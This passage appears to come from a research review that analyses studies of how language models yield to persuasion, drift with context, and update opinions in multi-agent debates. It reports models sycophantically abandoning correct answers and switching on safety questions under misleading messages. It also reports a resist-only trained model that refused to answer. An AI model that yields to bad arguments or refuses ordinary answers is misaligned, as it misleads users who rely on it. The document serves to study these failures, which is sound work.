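| Model | Knowledge: right at start (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Safety: right at start (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
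|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 51 | 85 | 85 | 12 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 | 71 | 96 | 75 | 24 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 86 | 95 | 75 | 27 | 61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 68 | 85 | 54 | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 90 | 98 | 70 | 75 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 97 | 99 | 72 | 94 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 95 | 98 | 75 | 81 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32 | 83 | 95 | 72 | 67 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24 | 73 | 88 | 55 | 46 | 28 |

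GPT-4o answered 55.85% of knowledge questions correctly before anyone argued with it, and kept 48.92% of those correct answers afterward. Tan and colleagues describe a greater loss, writing that the model kept its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases, but that figure is a share of all the questions, including those it had answered wrongly at the start (0.5585 × 0.4892 = 0.2732).

On knowledge questions, the gap (calculated here from the published shares) is 34 points for GPT-4o and only 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which adopted nearly every answer the persuader proposed. Even a positive gap does not prove that a model judged the arguments. The two shares come from different questions, and a model probably holds its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones. A model that yielded whenever it was unsure would therefore also show a positive gap.

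On safety questions, five of the seven open-weight models had a negative gap, meaning that misleading messages moved them more often than corrections did. GPT-4o lost few right answers on these questions but accepted only 26% of corrections. The 26% comes from about 70 questions, because GPT-4o got the other 402 right at the start.

Tan and colleagues see a trade-off between capability and adaptability, in which a more capable model relies more on what it learned in training and so becomes harder to correct. The knowledge results support this only weakly. GPT-4o corrected 85% of its wrong answers, but so did the much smaller Qwen2-7B, and Mistral-7B v0.2, the least accurate of the nine models, corrected 88%.

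They also warn that newer open-weight models may be becoming more sycophantic. On safety questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 31 percentage points more of its right answers than Qwen2-7B, but it also repaired 33 points more of its wrong ones. Mistral-7B v0.3 lost 21 points more than v0.2 and repaired 20 points more. Both newer versions were easier to move in either direction, which a count of lost answers alone would not show. Only Llama got worse on both measures, losing 14 points more of its right answers and repairing 19 points fewer of its wrong ones.

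The first turn changed the most answers, and later turns had less effect. This could happen even if models gave later messages just as much weight. If every message overturned half of the remaining right answers, a model with 100 right answers would lose 50, then 25, then 12 or 13. The models' confidence also shifted most in the first turn, but this too could happen with equal weight, since an answer whose probability has already dropped to 10% can fall by only 10 more percentage points.

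All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so the table does not describe current systems. Li and colleagues and Qian studied newer ones, but neither study measures how many right answers a model abandons under bad persuasion and how many wrong answers it corrects. It is therefore unknown whether 2026 models still have the weaknesses that Tan and colleagues found.

### Repeating a claim and adding arguments

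DuET-PD partly tests how models respond to repetition, because one of its seven kinds of message only repeats the claim, while the other six support it with a new appeal each time.

Adding appeals to the bare claim did not make the seven open-weight models easier to persuade. The bare claim overturned 76.0% of their right answers, compared with 74.0% for appeals to evidence and about 66% for appeals to emotion. Appeals to evidence made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandon more right answers (40.9%, up from 32.2%) but also correct more wrong ones (85.8%, up from 78.1%). The two increases were similar, so the evidence made these models easier to persuade without improving their judgement. GPT-4o mini had written most of this "evidence" on request, for false answers as well as true ones.

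These figures don't show how much repeating a claim a second and third time added to the effect of stating it once, because Tan and colleagues report the change by turn only as an average over all seven kinds of message. A direct test would compare three conditions: the same claim stated three times, the claim stated once and followed by two irrelevant messages of the same length, and a new argument of that length at each turn.

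*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) controlled for length, but within a single message. Its persuaders were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They persuaded the other model in 46.3% of cases when they sent only their final message, and in 65.8% when they included their reasoning. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text. A conclusion sentence, repeated to the same length, persuaded the other model in 70.9% of cases, more often than the real reasoning did. Meaningless padding succeeded in 62.3% of cases and random tokens in 61.6%.

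Much of the effect of repetition therefore came from length. The repeated conclusion beat the short message by 25 percentage points. Padding alone accounts for 16 of those points, and the repeated words account for the remaining 9 or so. The repeats would have added nothing under Yang and colleagues' rule, which ignores near-duplicates.

Content still mattered, because the success rate fell to 32.4% when the researchers inserted a different model's reasoning about the same question. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The models' preference for length contrasts with the results from DuET-PD, where short claims worked as well on open-weight models as longer appeals. This may be because a bare claim was already enough to make those models abandon three quarters of their right answers, which left less room for longer messages to do better.

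In one case that the researchers examined closely, Qwen2.5-7B gave each token of the persuader's conclusion about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. When they hid the conclusion but left the explanation, the message no longer persuaded the model. This is weak evidence that the model ignored the explanation, because hiding the conclusion also removes the answer that the message recommends.

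Models lost fewer right answers when they reasoned before responding. In the factual test, reasoning lowered the persuaders' success rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuaders kept their own reasoning private and 10.4 points when they shared it. A prompt that told the model to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also helped. But the factual test started only from right answers, so it cannot show whether the reasoning or the prompt also led models to reject corrections. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have this effect.

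### Drift from accumulated context

A model's stated opinions can also change when nobody is trying to persuade it. Besides the debates and one-sided persuasion described earlier, Geng and colleagues gave six models two everyday tasks. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as *Mandate for Leadership 2025* or *Development as Freedom*. In the research task, it searched the web for material on a similar topic and wrote a report. Before and after each task, the model answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and chose actions that implied a position.

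The table shows the percentage of stated opinions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column is for persuaders who relied on factual information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
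| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok-4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Jiayi Geng, one of the paper's lead authors, later wrote in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of questions after "being trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The word "trained" is a mistake, since the researchers placed the text in the model's context window, and the same article states that the drift occurred without parameter updates. Unlike a change made by training, such a shift would not carry over to a new conversation without the text. Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each task, so their results don't show how long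 the shifts last.

Reading moved the models' stated opinions towards the politics of the text. The conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because the models began with mostly progressive answers and had further to move. For two conservative works, more text generally produced more change, up to the maximum of 80,000 tokens. Two progressive works either changed opinions early or left them largely stable.

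Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text causes the drift more than its statements on the survey topic do. They tested this by removing the sentences most similar to the topic and, separately, by giving the model only those sentences. Removing them had no consistent effect, which supports the conclusion, but the second test does not support it for Grok-4. On the ten topics tested, full conservative texts changed 90% of Grok-4's answers and full progressive texts changed 70%. Fifty relevant sentences alone changed the same shares. Apparently, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text could produce the shift without the other.

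The changes in action are harder to interpret. For most models, they were about as common after research as after reading, even though reading changed more stated opinions. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its actions after reading and 9.9% after research. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between responses. The paper's main results don't show how much, because they include no baseline in which a model is asked the same question twice with nothing in between. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated opinions changed after research, which gives a rough upper limit on this variation for its stated opinions.

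Debate and persuasion produced higher percentages than reading, but the questions were different, so the gap does not measure how much more powerful deliberate persuasion is. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and safety requests that one model would fulfil and the other would refuse. A model that changed sides on a safety request may have started or stopped helping with something harmful. Geng and colleagues note that Claude-4-Sonnet's refusals tended to convince its partner that a request was harmful. Some of the changes counted in GPT-5's 72.7% could therefore be improvements.

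The ranking of persuasion techniques also depends on how opinion change is measured. Factual information most often changed GPT-5's choice between two statements, but appeals to values moved its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 the most, by 35.6 points compared with 29.4 for factual information.

### Tracking a user's changing opinions

An assistant that talks to someone for months has to notice when that person's opinion changes, as well as manage its own. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) wrote and generated 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which a user's views on health, politics, personal values or products develop. Seven models from 2024 read the sessions and estimated the user's stance, and the researchers compared these estimates with human ratings.

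One of their scores, which resembles the gap between repaired and lost answers, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. The score ranges from −1 to 1. When the models could consult earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and Llama-3 8B scored 0.19.

Myakala and colleagues conclude that all the models face a tradeoff between resisting drift and responding to genuine changes in the user's stance, but their drift score cannot support this. The score is 1 minus the similarity between the movement of the model's estimate and the movement of the user's rated stance. If the user's stance stays the same, the score is 1 whatever the model does. If the raters recorded a small change, a model that correctly follows it gets a lower score.

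When the models saw only the current session, the six models other than GPT-4o ranked in the same order on resistance to drift as on sensitivity to genuine changes, so even at face value the scores do not show a general trade-off between the two. The histories are also fixed texts, so a model under test cannot influence the user, and the benchmark provides little evidence on whether assistants cause their users' opinions to drift.

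### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced *Persuasion-Balanced Training* to teach a model both to resist persuasion and to be open to it. It uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

The pairs came from discussions of trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models first answered independently, because otherwise the second to answer tended to copy the first. They then took turns as persuader and listener. At each turn, the program generated several alternative replies using different instructions, such as to argue emotionally or to resist persuasion. These alternatives formed a tree in which each branch was one way the conversation could have gone. A branch ended when the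 models agreed or after four turns.

Each reply $y$ receives a score $s(y)$:

$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

Here $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the direct responses $y'$ to that reply. Suppose a model starts with the right answer and its partner challenges it. If the model defends the answer and two possible responses also give the right answer, its reply scores 3. If it gives in and both responses are wrong, its reply scores 0. The program pairs alternative replies that give different answers and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. When the model starts with a wrong answer, the same procedure can teach it to accept a correction.

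As written, the formula can also score an error above a correct answer. A listener that accepts a correction ends the discussion and scores 1, but one that insists on its wrong answer scores 2 if two possible responses repeat the right answer. The results suggest that such cases did little harm overall.

Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two directions. They then trained Llama-3.1-70B and tested it on new conversations, split evenly between those where it had to keep a right answer and those where it had to give up a wrong one. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 80.4% on the first kind and from 61.5% to 68.7% on the second. A version trained only to resist got 13.7% of the second kind right.

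The resist-only model also shows that a one-sided test can mislead. Its accuracy was about 44% both before and after it was asked "Are you sure?", because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer. Measuring only the change in accuracy, a drop of 0.4 points, would make the model look almost perfectly stable. With balanced training, accuracy stayed at about 73%. On the test of Xu and colleagues, balanced training reduced the rate of adopted misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7%, while resist-only training reduced it to 15.1%.

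Balanced training also improved teamwork. Without it, when Llama-3.1-70B discussed trivia questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. The first speaker is also the first to reconsider after reading its partner's answer, so the stronger model often adopted the weaker model's errors when it spoke first. The accuracy gap between the two speaking orders was 82% as large as the original gap in ability between the models. Balanced training of the larger model reduced this to 18% and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%.

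On commonsense questions that the training had not covered, changing the speaking order changed the team's accuracy by 5.3 points without balanced training and 0.8 points with it. Average accuracy was 75.9% without balanced training and 78.1% with it, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the bad order.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a trained Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer. The probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative correctly predicted whether it switched in 95.9% of cases. How confident the speakers sounded had no significant effect. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers against its own knowledge. This helps when it can recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce, but it may still reject a correct answer to which it gives a low probability, however good the argument.

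### Holistic DPO and its costs

Tan and colleagues used a method they call *Holistic DPO* to train Llama-3.1-8B both to resist misleading messages and to accept corrections. They gave GPT-4o mini the right answers and had it write an ideal reply to every message, politely refuting the misleading ones and gratefully accepting the corrections. One set of training pairs rewarded these replies over Llama's own, a second rewarded right answers to the question after persuasion, and a third rewarded right answers before any persuasion.

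For comparison, they trained a resist-only version without the examples of accepting corrections. They also tried prompting the untrained model to be cautious, accept correct information and resist incorrect information.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Safety: right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
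| Cautious prompt | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Resist-only training | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Resist-only training produced a model very close to the immovable one in the table of four answers. Holistic DPO did much better on safety questions, where the model lost far fewer right answers and corrected almost as many wrong ones as before. On knowledge questions, it still lost nearly three quarters of its right answers, and the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by 9 percentage points.

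The wording of the safety questions may partly explain the safety result. In one published example, the two wrong options explain how to create a fake identity, and the right one recommends a financial adviser. A model could resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion on such questions by learning to choose the harmless option, whatever the persuader argued, but knowledge questions rarely contain such a clue. The share of safety questions that the model answered correctly before any persuasion rose from 72 to 89%, which is consistent with this explanation.

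Training on more questions did not always give better results. With a fifth of the training questions, the model gave up 24.6% of its correct safety answers and corrected 86.4% of its wrong ones, a gap of 62 points. With all of them, it gave up fewer correct answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and the gap was 56 points. Tan and colleagues tested the trained model on new questions, but with the same seven kinds of message, written mainly by the same model. The training might work less well against a persuader who argues differently.

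Both Persuasion-Balanced Training and Holistic DPO also require known correct answers, which opinion questions lack. If developers instead used the answers the model already rates as plausible, they could make an agent more likely to keep the opinions it learned in earlier training than to keep the stance it was assigned.

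## Fitting opinion models to recorded discussions among agents

In the persuasion experiments of the previous section, researchers chose what one side would argue and counted how often the other side gave in. In a group discussion, every agent both argues and listens. An agent whose opinion barely changes may be holding on to its initial stance, but its neighbours may also agree with it, or that stance may match what the model learned in training. Researchers try to separate these influences by fitting opinion models to recorded discussions.

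Researchers first run a discussion and turn each message into a number for the agent's stance. They then take an update rule, such as DeGroot averaging, and choose the weights that bring its predictions closest to the recorded stances, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors (*least squares*). Suppose an agent at 0.8 reads a neighbour at 0.2 and moves to 0.7. It may have closed a sixth of the gap to its neighbour, or a third of the gap to some fixed opinion at 0.5. If the agent later returns to 0.8, reads a neighbour also at 0.8, and again moves to 0.7, only the fixed opinion, of these two explanations, accounts for the change. Least squares makes this kind of comparison over many steps at once.

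A rule with more adjustable weights can always match the recorded discussions at least as closely as a rule with fewer, because it can also match chance patterns that will not recur. A good test therefore uses *held-out* runs, which are discussions not used in the fitting.

### Averaging on a neutral topic

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. They chose this question to find a topic on which models would have few opinions from training. All five agents ran on the same model, and each started with a different stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each message was.

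In one version, agents saw their own previous message and the others' current ones, and the researchers fitted the DeGroot model. In the other, each agent's first message also stayed in the prompt, and they fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which adds a pull toward the initial stance. The average fitted susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so by this measure the agents kept little of their initial stances. If every agent weighted all five opinions equally, the differences between their opinions would eventually shrink to 18% of their original size at a susceptibility of 0.82 and to 2% at 0.98.

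The prompts make the fit hard to interpret. He and colleagues first told agents that they could keep, modify or change their views, but before every later message instructed them to "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions." An agent that obeys will average, so the fit partly measures how well agents follow that instruction. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat opposing views without it.

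The two fits also come from different discussions, run with different prompts. DeGroot averaging is the special case of the Friedkin-Johnsen model with no pull toward the agents' initial opinions, so it can never have the smaller error when both are fitted to the same data. It had the smaller error for all five language models, which is possible only because the data differed, so the comparison cannot show which rule describes the agents better.

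DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot averaging almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009. Once five agents share a stance and keep it, any set of averaging weights predicts the next round correctly, so a small error may reflect early agreement more than accurate weights. He et al. report no test on held-out runs.

They also put one agent from each of the five models into a mixed group. Mistral Large had the lowest susceptibility in this group (0.86), although it had the highest when each model was grouped with copies of itself. DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 76% of its weight in the DeGroot version and none in the Friedkin-Johnsen version. He and colleagues caution that the mixed-group results depend on one assignment of starting stances. They describe Llama 3.3 as keeping its extremely negative position more strongly, but its fitted susceptibility was 1, which means no pull to the initial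 stance. It changed slowly because it gave 69% of its weight to its own latest stance.

Other researchers have found that averaging describes agents poorly. Probine and colleagues cite experiments by Yazici and colleagues at EPFL in which networked agents did not converge to the consensus that the DeGroot averaging model predicts.

### A pull towards the model's own opinion

Probine and colleagues chose topics on which models do have opinions: climate change, vaccines and gun control. For each topic and each of three small open-weight models, 30 agents posted to one another over a random network for about ten time steps. The researchers fitted eight rules to 24 runs and tested them on eight others. The most complete rule, apart from a term that gives more weight to like-minded neighbours, was

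$$x_i(k+1) = w_s\,x_i(k) + w_n\,\bar x_i(k) + w_0\,x_i(0) + w_b\,b$$

Here $\bar x_i(k)$ is the average stance of agent $i$'s neighbours and $b$ is a fixed opinion shared by all agents. The weights on the agent's latest stance ($w_s$), its neighbours' average stance ($w_n$), its initial stance ($w_0$) and the fixed opinion ($w_b$) add up to 1. The term with $b$ represents model bias.

Adding the bias term reduced the cumulative error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56 to 66% for Qwen3. The reduction for Gemma 3 was in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly. Adding a pull towards the initial stance or favouring like-minded neighbours made almost no difference. In some cases, a rule that ignored the neighbours predicted best.

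The last column of the table shows how much of its initial stance a group would keep in the long run if all its agents started with the same stance. Probine and colleagues do not report this value, which is calculated from the fitted weights as $w_0/(w_0+w_b)$.

| Model and topic | Latest stance | Neighbours | Initial stance | Model bias | Opinion $b$ | Initial stance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
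| Gemma 3, climate | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 2% |
| Gemma 3, guns | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, guns | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2% |
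| Qwen3, guns | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1% |

The long-run effect of the initial-stance weight depends on its size relative to the bias weight. For Llama 3.1, an initial-stance weight of only 0.04 per step preserves up to 12% of the initial stance. The large weight on the latest stance slows the change but preserves nothing in the long run, and its size depends on how much time the researchers count as one step.

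The low weight of the initial stance is surprising. Before every post, each agent received a reminder of its persona, described as its "stable perspective", which should have worked like anchored forgetting. Either the reminders did not work that way, or the scoring missed part of their effect.

Random errors in the scores can create an apparent pull. If an agent's true opinion never changes but its scores vary randomly, an unusually high score will tend to be followed by a lower one, and the drop will appear in the fit as movement towards a fixed opinion. But random error is unlikely to explain the whole pull, because if the agents had kept their original opinions, their initial scores would have helped to predict later ones, and $w_0$ would have been larger.

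All nine values of $b$ are positive, so every model moved towards agreement with the statement on every topic. The models may have held those views, but the same pattern would appear if they tended to agree with any statement they were given, or if the two reference texts made posts look more favourable than they were. Probine and colleagues accept that the bias term may combine the effects of training, prompts, typical language and measurement.

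The bias term explains how a group's average opinion moved, but it hardly improved predictions of how widely opinions varied within the group.

### Hidden anchors and leaving the initial range

Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent its own fixed opinion instead of one shared by the whole group. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases and giving probabilities for their top five. Over five rounds, each agent revised its list after seeing its own previous answer and that of one neighbour, with explanations. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three models, which gave 90 runs. For each disease, their rule is

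$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + c\,[x_j(k)-x_i(k)] + h_i\,[b_i-x_i(k)]$$

The term with $c$ moves agent $i$ towards its neighbour $j$. The term with $h_i$ moves it towards its *hidden anchor* $b_i$, which the researchers infer from how the agent's answers change. This pull is closer to model bias than to ordinary anchoring, which is a pull towards the agent's initial stance. It becomes ordinary anchoring only if $b_i$ equals the agent's first answer.

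Opinions usually change little from one round to the next, so a rule that predicted no change at all could look accurate. Pokharel and Dantu therefore scored predictions of the change itself:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the rule}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average change}}$$

A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that does no better than predicting the average change scores 0. A score of −0.94 means the rule's squared error is almost twice that of predicting the average change. The first three columns below give scores on held-out runs, and the last gives the hidden-anchor rule's score on the runs used for fitting.

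| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Hidden anchor, fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 0.61 |

On the fitted runs, the hidden anchor seems to explain most of the change in all three models, but the held-out runs support this only for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, the rule had matched random variation in the runs used for fitting. Even for Llama, the test is fairly easy, because each held-out run uses the same case as a fitted run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The test therefore does not show that anchors from nine diseases would predict results for a tenth.

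Pokharel and Dantu write that gpt-oss-20b is anchored to its starting belief and that the Friedkin-Johnsen model does best for it on the held-out test. Their results do not support this, since DeGroot averaging did slightly better. Adding a pull toward the initial stance did not improve the average held-out score for any of the three language models.

A hidden anchor can pull an opinion outside the group's initial range, which classical averaging cannot do. Suppose all three agents give a disease a probability of 0.60, their anchors are at 0.95, and the strength of the pull, $h_i$, is 0.34, close to the average for each of the three models in the study. Averaging would leave the agents at 0.60, but the hidden anchors move them to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five. In one Llama run, the probability given to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's first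 estimate. Llama's anchors were typically much further outside the initial range than the other two models' anchors.

Double counting could produce the same rise without a hidden anchor. In a simplified case with two possible diagnoses, an agent that starts from even odds and reaches 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. If it treats its neighbour's 60% as new, independent evidence in each of five rounds, its odds rise to 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and its probability to 92%. In the fitted rule, this would look like a pull towards a high anchor. Running the discussion again with a new seed would probably not reveal the mistake, because the same disease would tend to lead again. Pokharel and Dantu warn that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and did not find it inside the model.

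Small departures from the initial range may also be due to chance. The researchers compared the highest of three initial estimates with the highest of fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later fifteen in 83% of runs. With each model, about 75% of runs exceeded the initial range by more than 0.02. Only the larger departures differed in frequency between models, with 77% of Llama runs exceeding the range by more than 0.10, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss.

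The pull did not reliably lead groups to the correct disease, which ended as the favourite in 43% of runs with Llama and 57% with the other two models.

### Whether debate changes the expected belief

A systematic pull seems to contradict a result in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). The paper argues that debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. This would make the belief a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

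In their model, agents count evidence without forgetting, as in the earlier theory section, but with one count for each possible answer. In each round, every agent picks an answer at random with probabilities equal to its beliefs. It then reads the answers of its neighbours, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If an agent has a total count of $n$ and a belief $p$ in the correct answer, and $C$ of the $m$ answers it reads are correct, its new belief is

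$$p' = \frac{np + C}{n+m}$$

If the neighbours' average belief also equals $p$, the expected number of correct answers is $mp$, and the expected new belief is $(np+mp)/(n+m) = p$. This completes the proof, which depends entirely on that assumption.

Individual beliefs can change even when the expected belief stays constant. For example, suppose an agent with a total count of 5 and a belief of 0.60 reads three answers from agents with the same belief. There is a 22% chance that all three answers are correct, which raises its belief to 0.75, and a 6% chance that all three are wrong, which lowers it to 0.38. The average over all outcomes is still 0.60. The example also shows that an opinion can leave the initial range without any hidden pull, because each answer is entirely for or against the correct option and is therefore more extreme than the 0.60 belief behind it.

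The theorem fails if agents have any other reason to change their beliefs. With a hidden anchor at $b$, the expected change is $h(b-p)$, which is zero only if the belief already equals the anchor. Several later papers remove one of the theorem's assumptions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion, which raises the expected belief if the critique favours the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by confidence and shows that the expected belief can rise if confident agents are more often correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues. In that theory, agents infer a shared underlying concept from one another's answers, and debate can do better than an initial majority vote.

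The experiments conflict less than the theories. Choi and colleagues had five agents debate questions from seven benchmarks and found that average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. But changes could cancel out in this average if a model's bias pulled agents towards the right answer on some questions and towards a wrong one on others. Flat accuracy is therefore compatible with the strong pull that Pokharel and Dantu inferred for Llama, especially as that pull often led to a wrong diagnosis.

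Debate also did not improve on a simple vote on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy across the benchmarks, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate sometimes helped when the agents had different personas. On medical questions, a group with personas such as doctor and psychologist reached 84% after two rounds, compared with 82% for a vote. But on school mathematics, a group that included a mathematician and a lawyer dropped to 80%, compared with 94% for a vote.

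Choi and colleagues then made some answers more persistent. If an agent's answer matched the previous round's majority, the program kept it and let only the other agents revise. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 71 to 75%, still slightly below a vote without any debate. When the program kept every correct answer, accuracy rose to 83%. This second rule is impractical because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance, but the comparison indicates that keeping answers helps only to the extent that there is a reliable way to choose which ones to keep.

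### Separating opinion, agreement and influence

When two agents converge, they may be persuading each other, moving towards an opinion they both acquired in training, or agreeing with whatever statement the researchers put to them. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) separated these causes by asking about each statement in both positive and negated form, such as "Vaccinations are necessary for public health" and "Vaccinations are not necessary for public health".

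An agent with a consistent opinion should reverse its answer when the statement is negated, but an *agreement bias* pushes both answers towards yes. Suppose an agent scores +1.5 on the positive form and −0.5 on the negated form, on a scale from −2 to 2. Half the difference between the scores, 1.0, reflects its opinion, and their average, 0.5, reflects its tendency to agree.

Pairs of agents discussed twelve statements for five rounds, with 25 discussions for every combination of initial stances. After each round, the researchers asked for the agents' opinions and then removed the question from the conversation. They modelled each change of stance as a sum of four pulls:

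$$\Delta x_i = A\,(x_j-x_i) + B\,(\pm b-x_i) + C\,(2-x_i) + D\,(x_1(0)-x_i)$$

$A$ measures the influence of the other agent. $B$ measures the pull towards the model's opinion $b$ on the topic, which changes sign when the statement is negated. $C$ measures the pull towards full agreement. $D$ applies only to the second speaker and measures its pull towards the first speaker's opening stance. Brockers and colleagues call this effect anchoring, but their model has no term for an agent's pull towards its own initial stance, so it cannot measure anchoring in that sense. All four effects can fade over the discussion.

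In all six models, the pull towards the model's own opinion explained more of the change than any other single effect. Agents also moved towards opinions that resembled the answers the models gave without a persona. The other agent's influence usually came second. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, it tended to be at least as strong as the pull towards the model's own opinion, but these two models also changed their stances least, so their partners did not necessarily move them far. Agreement bias was strong in Llama-3.1-8B, near zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the pull that Probine and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 could therefore be agreement bias.

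Most opinions settled within one or two rounds, and all the pulls then weakened quickly in most models. Agents recorded only from round three onward would therefore seem very persistent, even though they were often holding positions they had moved to in earlier rounds. Grok was an exception, because the distance between its two agents stayed roughly constant.

Some agents never adopted their assigned opinion. To create an opponent of vaccination, the researchers had the model write a monologue from that point of view, then gave the monologue to a new copy of the model as the persona's thoughts. This worked in one case, where the agent scored −1.98. In another, Llama objected to promoting anti-vaccination views and wrote mostly in favour of vaccines, and the "opponent" scored +1.99 before the discussion began. A study that used the assigned score as the starting point would record a large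 change of opinion in this agent, although it had not heard any arguments.

Brockers and colleagues also tried to make assigned opinions last by *fine-tuning*, or further training, a model on texts that express them. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement, chose 725 for each level, and trained a separate version of Mixtral on each set. The opinions these versions moved towards matched the assigned opinions much more closely than before. The fine-tuned model was the only model tested that moved towards a negative stance when agents were assigned strong disagreement.

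Fine-tuning makes an opinion persistent by making the model's bias favor the assigned stance. The fine-tuned agents also showed a trend towards more influence from their partners, so they apparently still responded to them. However, the experiment covered only one model and one topic, and did not compare good arguments with bad ones. Some of the training messages contained misinformation, and a model trained to return to a false claim will also return to it after a sound correction.

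### Which force keeps a stance in place

Model bias can make an agent look loyal to its assigned opinion. For example, Probine and colleagues fitted weights to Llama 3.1 on gun control, where the model's own opinion is 0.85. If the group starts out evenly balanced, the fitted rule predicts that an agent starting at +1 settles at about 0.87 and one starting at −1 settles at about 0.64. The first agent seems to have kept its opinion and the second seems to have changed sides, but both follow the same rule and are equally attached to their initial opinions. An experiment that assigned only supportive personas would greatly overestimate how well agents keep their opinions.

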